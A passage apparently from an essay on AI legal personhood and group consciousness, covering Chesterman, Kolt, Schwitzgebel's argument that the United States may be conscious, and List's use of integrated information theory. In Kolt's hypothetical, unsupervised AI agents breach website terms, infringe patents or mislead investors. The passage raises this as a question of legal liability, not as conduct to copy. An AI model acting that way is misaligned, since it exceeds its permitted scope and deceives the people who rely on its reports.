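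Chesterman argues less convincingly that AI differs from companies because people can ultimately trace a company's decisions to human beings. The ferry disaster shows that people can trace those decisions and still find no one who deserves enough of the blame. His point about money is stronger, although a government could partly meet it by making each electronic person carry insurance. The government would still need to give manufacturers a reason to build safer systems, perhaps by charging them the premiums.

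Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that AI agents will be subjects of law in practice, whatever their legal status, because their actions will either comply with the law or break it. In his example, a startup founder has one agent collect market data from websites, another find product ideas in patents, and a third write forecasts for investors. Without further human supervision, the agents might break the websites' terms, infringe a patent or mislead the investors. Kolt also expects AI agents to use contracts and courts, and to help write and enforce laws. Laws in California and New York already refer to AI conduct that would be a crime, such as theft, if a human did it.

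Much of the apparent conflict between Kolt's view and Chesterman's comes from their terms. "Subject of law" here describes how a system behaves, while "legal person" describes who can hold rights and duties. Kolt and Chesterman can both accept that an AI agent may do something the law forbids without being a legal person. That leaves open who should pay when the founder could not reasonably have foreseen what the agents would do.

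### Is the United States conscious?

A being that can suffer may have moral status, whatever its legal position. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) argues that many philosophers should take seriously the idea that groups can have experiences. Materialists hold that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. They usually accept that rabbits are conscious too, and that intelligent aliens could be, even with very different bodies.

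Schwitzgebel then imagines two kinds of alien. Supersquids have brains spread across a thousand tentacles, which can detach and swim away while exchanging light signals so fast that the animal still thinks as one. If supersquids are conscious, a conscious being can be in separate pieces. Antheads look like woolly mammoths and love Shakespeare, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects, none of which knows who Shakespeare was. A conscious being can consist of smaller creatures if antheads are conscious.

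The United States is also in separate pieces and has living creatures as parts. It pursues goals, responds to threats and monitors itself through institutions such as the Census Bureau. Schwitzgebel thinks it does these things at least as intelligently as a small mammal. He also compares the amount of information involved. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ nerve cells with about $10^{3}$ connections each, which makes $10^{14}$ connections. The country has about $3 \times 10^{8}$ people, and an eye has about $10^{8}$ light-sensitive cells. If one part in 300 of what people see counts as information from other people, the number of visual connections is

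$$3 \times 10^{8} \times 10^{8} \times \tfrac{1}{300} = 10^{14}$$

The match depends on the figure of 1/300, which is a rough choice. Schwitzgebel accepts that the amount of information is not enough, since a huge computer download presumably feels nothing. The information also has to guide coordinated action, and he thinks it does in a country.

The philosopher Fred Dretske objected that a country's representations depend on the minds of its people, as the marks on a chart depend on sailors. Schwitzgebel replies that citizens are part of the country, while sailors are not part of the chart. Others propose that no conscious being can have conscious parts. Schwitzgebel answers that a person whose nerve cells were gradually replaced by tiny conscious creatures doing the same jobs would then stop being conscious while behaving exactly as before. Kammerer's *How a Materialist Can Deny That the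 United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) offers materialists another way to avoid the conclusion. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that Kammerer's principle looks ad hoc and may not exclude all existing groups.

Chalmers suggested a more serious objection, without endorsing it. A country's abilities may come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from the connections between them. If an anthead had two intelligent little people in its hump who talked to each other and steered, its clever behaviour would be good evidence that they were conscious but poor evidence that the whole animal was. Similarly, each analyst who helps a government find a terrorist is far more intelligent than a rabbit, whereas no single cell in a rabbit's brain can find food.

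Schwitzgebel's conclusion is conditional, so a reader can also treat it as a reason to doubt materialism. In a 2012 announcement of the draft, *New Paper in Draft*, he left open which response was right.

### Awareness without experience

List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, separates two senses of "conscious". The first is awareness: an organisation can be conscious of a fact, as the FBI can be of a clue, if it has the information and can use and report it. The second is experience, which would require the organisation itself to feel something, as a person with a headache does. List thinks group agents clearly have awareness but probably have little or no experience.

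His argument relies on integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues, which links experience to how strongly the parts of a system depend on one another. To measure this, one divides the system into two parts, A and B, at the place where they depend on each other least. In a simplified version of the theory, the amount of integration is

$$\Phi = EI(A \to B) + EI(B \to A)$$

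Here EI(A → B) is the uncertainty, in bits, about B's next state when B's present state is known but A's is random. EI(B → A) is the same with A and B swapped. If two switches each copy the other's position at every step, a switch's present position gives no information about its next one, so each direction contributes 1 bit and Φ is 2. Φ is 0 if each switch reverses its own position instead, because neither then depends on the other.

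List gives three reasons to expect a company to have a low Φ. Its departments are fairly self-contained. Even its board could keep working if some directors began to act at random, because the others would adjust. Most of the information processing happens inside individual heads. He estimates that a group's Φ would be far lower than that of a mouse's brain.

This reply is tentative because the theory is controversial and nobody can calculate Φ for a real company. List needs only the weaker claim that rich experience requires a high Φ. He mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's objection that a system could have a very high Φ while doing only mechanical arithmetic, which would count against treating a high Φ as sufficient. Another theory, which links consciousness to a central "workspace" that gathers information and shares it widely, could allow for conscious groups. *What it might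 be like to be a group agent* also argues that groups could in principle integrate information strongly enough. This would not make existing companies conscious, but it matters for future organisations whose AI members might exchange information much more directly than people can.

### Intelligence and moral concern

On many moral views, a being deserves concern only if its life can feel good or bad to it. On these views, a trapped rabbit deserves concern even though it is not very intelligent, while a chess engine that loses its queen does not. When a company goes bankrupt, its employees may lose their wages and its investors their savings, but the company itself is not a victim if it feels nothing. It may still need rights, such as the right to own property, but these are justified by what they do for people. Making the company more intelligent would not change this, so it can deserve blame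 even if it has no claim to sympathy.

A rival view does not require experience. Some philosophers think someone's life goes well to the extent that their desires come true, and on most theories of desire an agent could have desires without feeling anything. A company or an AI system might then be better or worse off, and agency would matter morally in its own right. But this view also suggests that a company that misses its profit target has suffered a misfortune of its own, beyond any loss to its staff and owners. Few people believe that, though Schwitzgebel would warn against trusting intuitions about beings so unlike humans.

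An AI assistant is a harder case than a company. It learned to write from people's descriptions of their feelings, so it can produce similar descriptions whether or not it has feelings.
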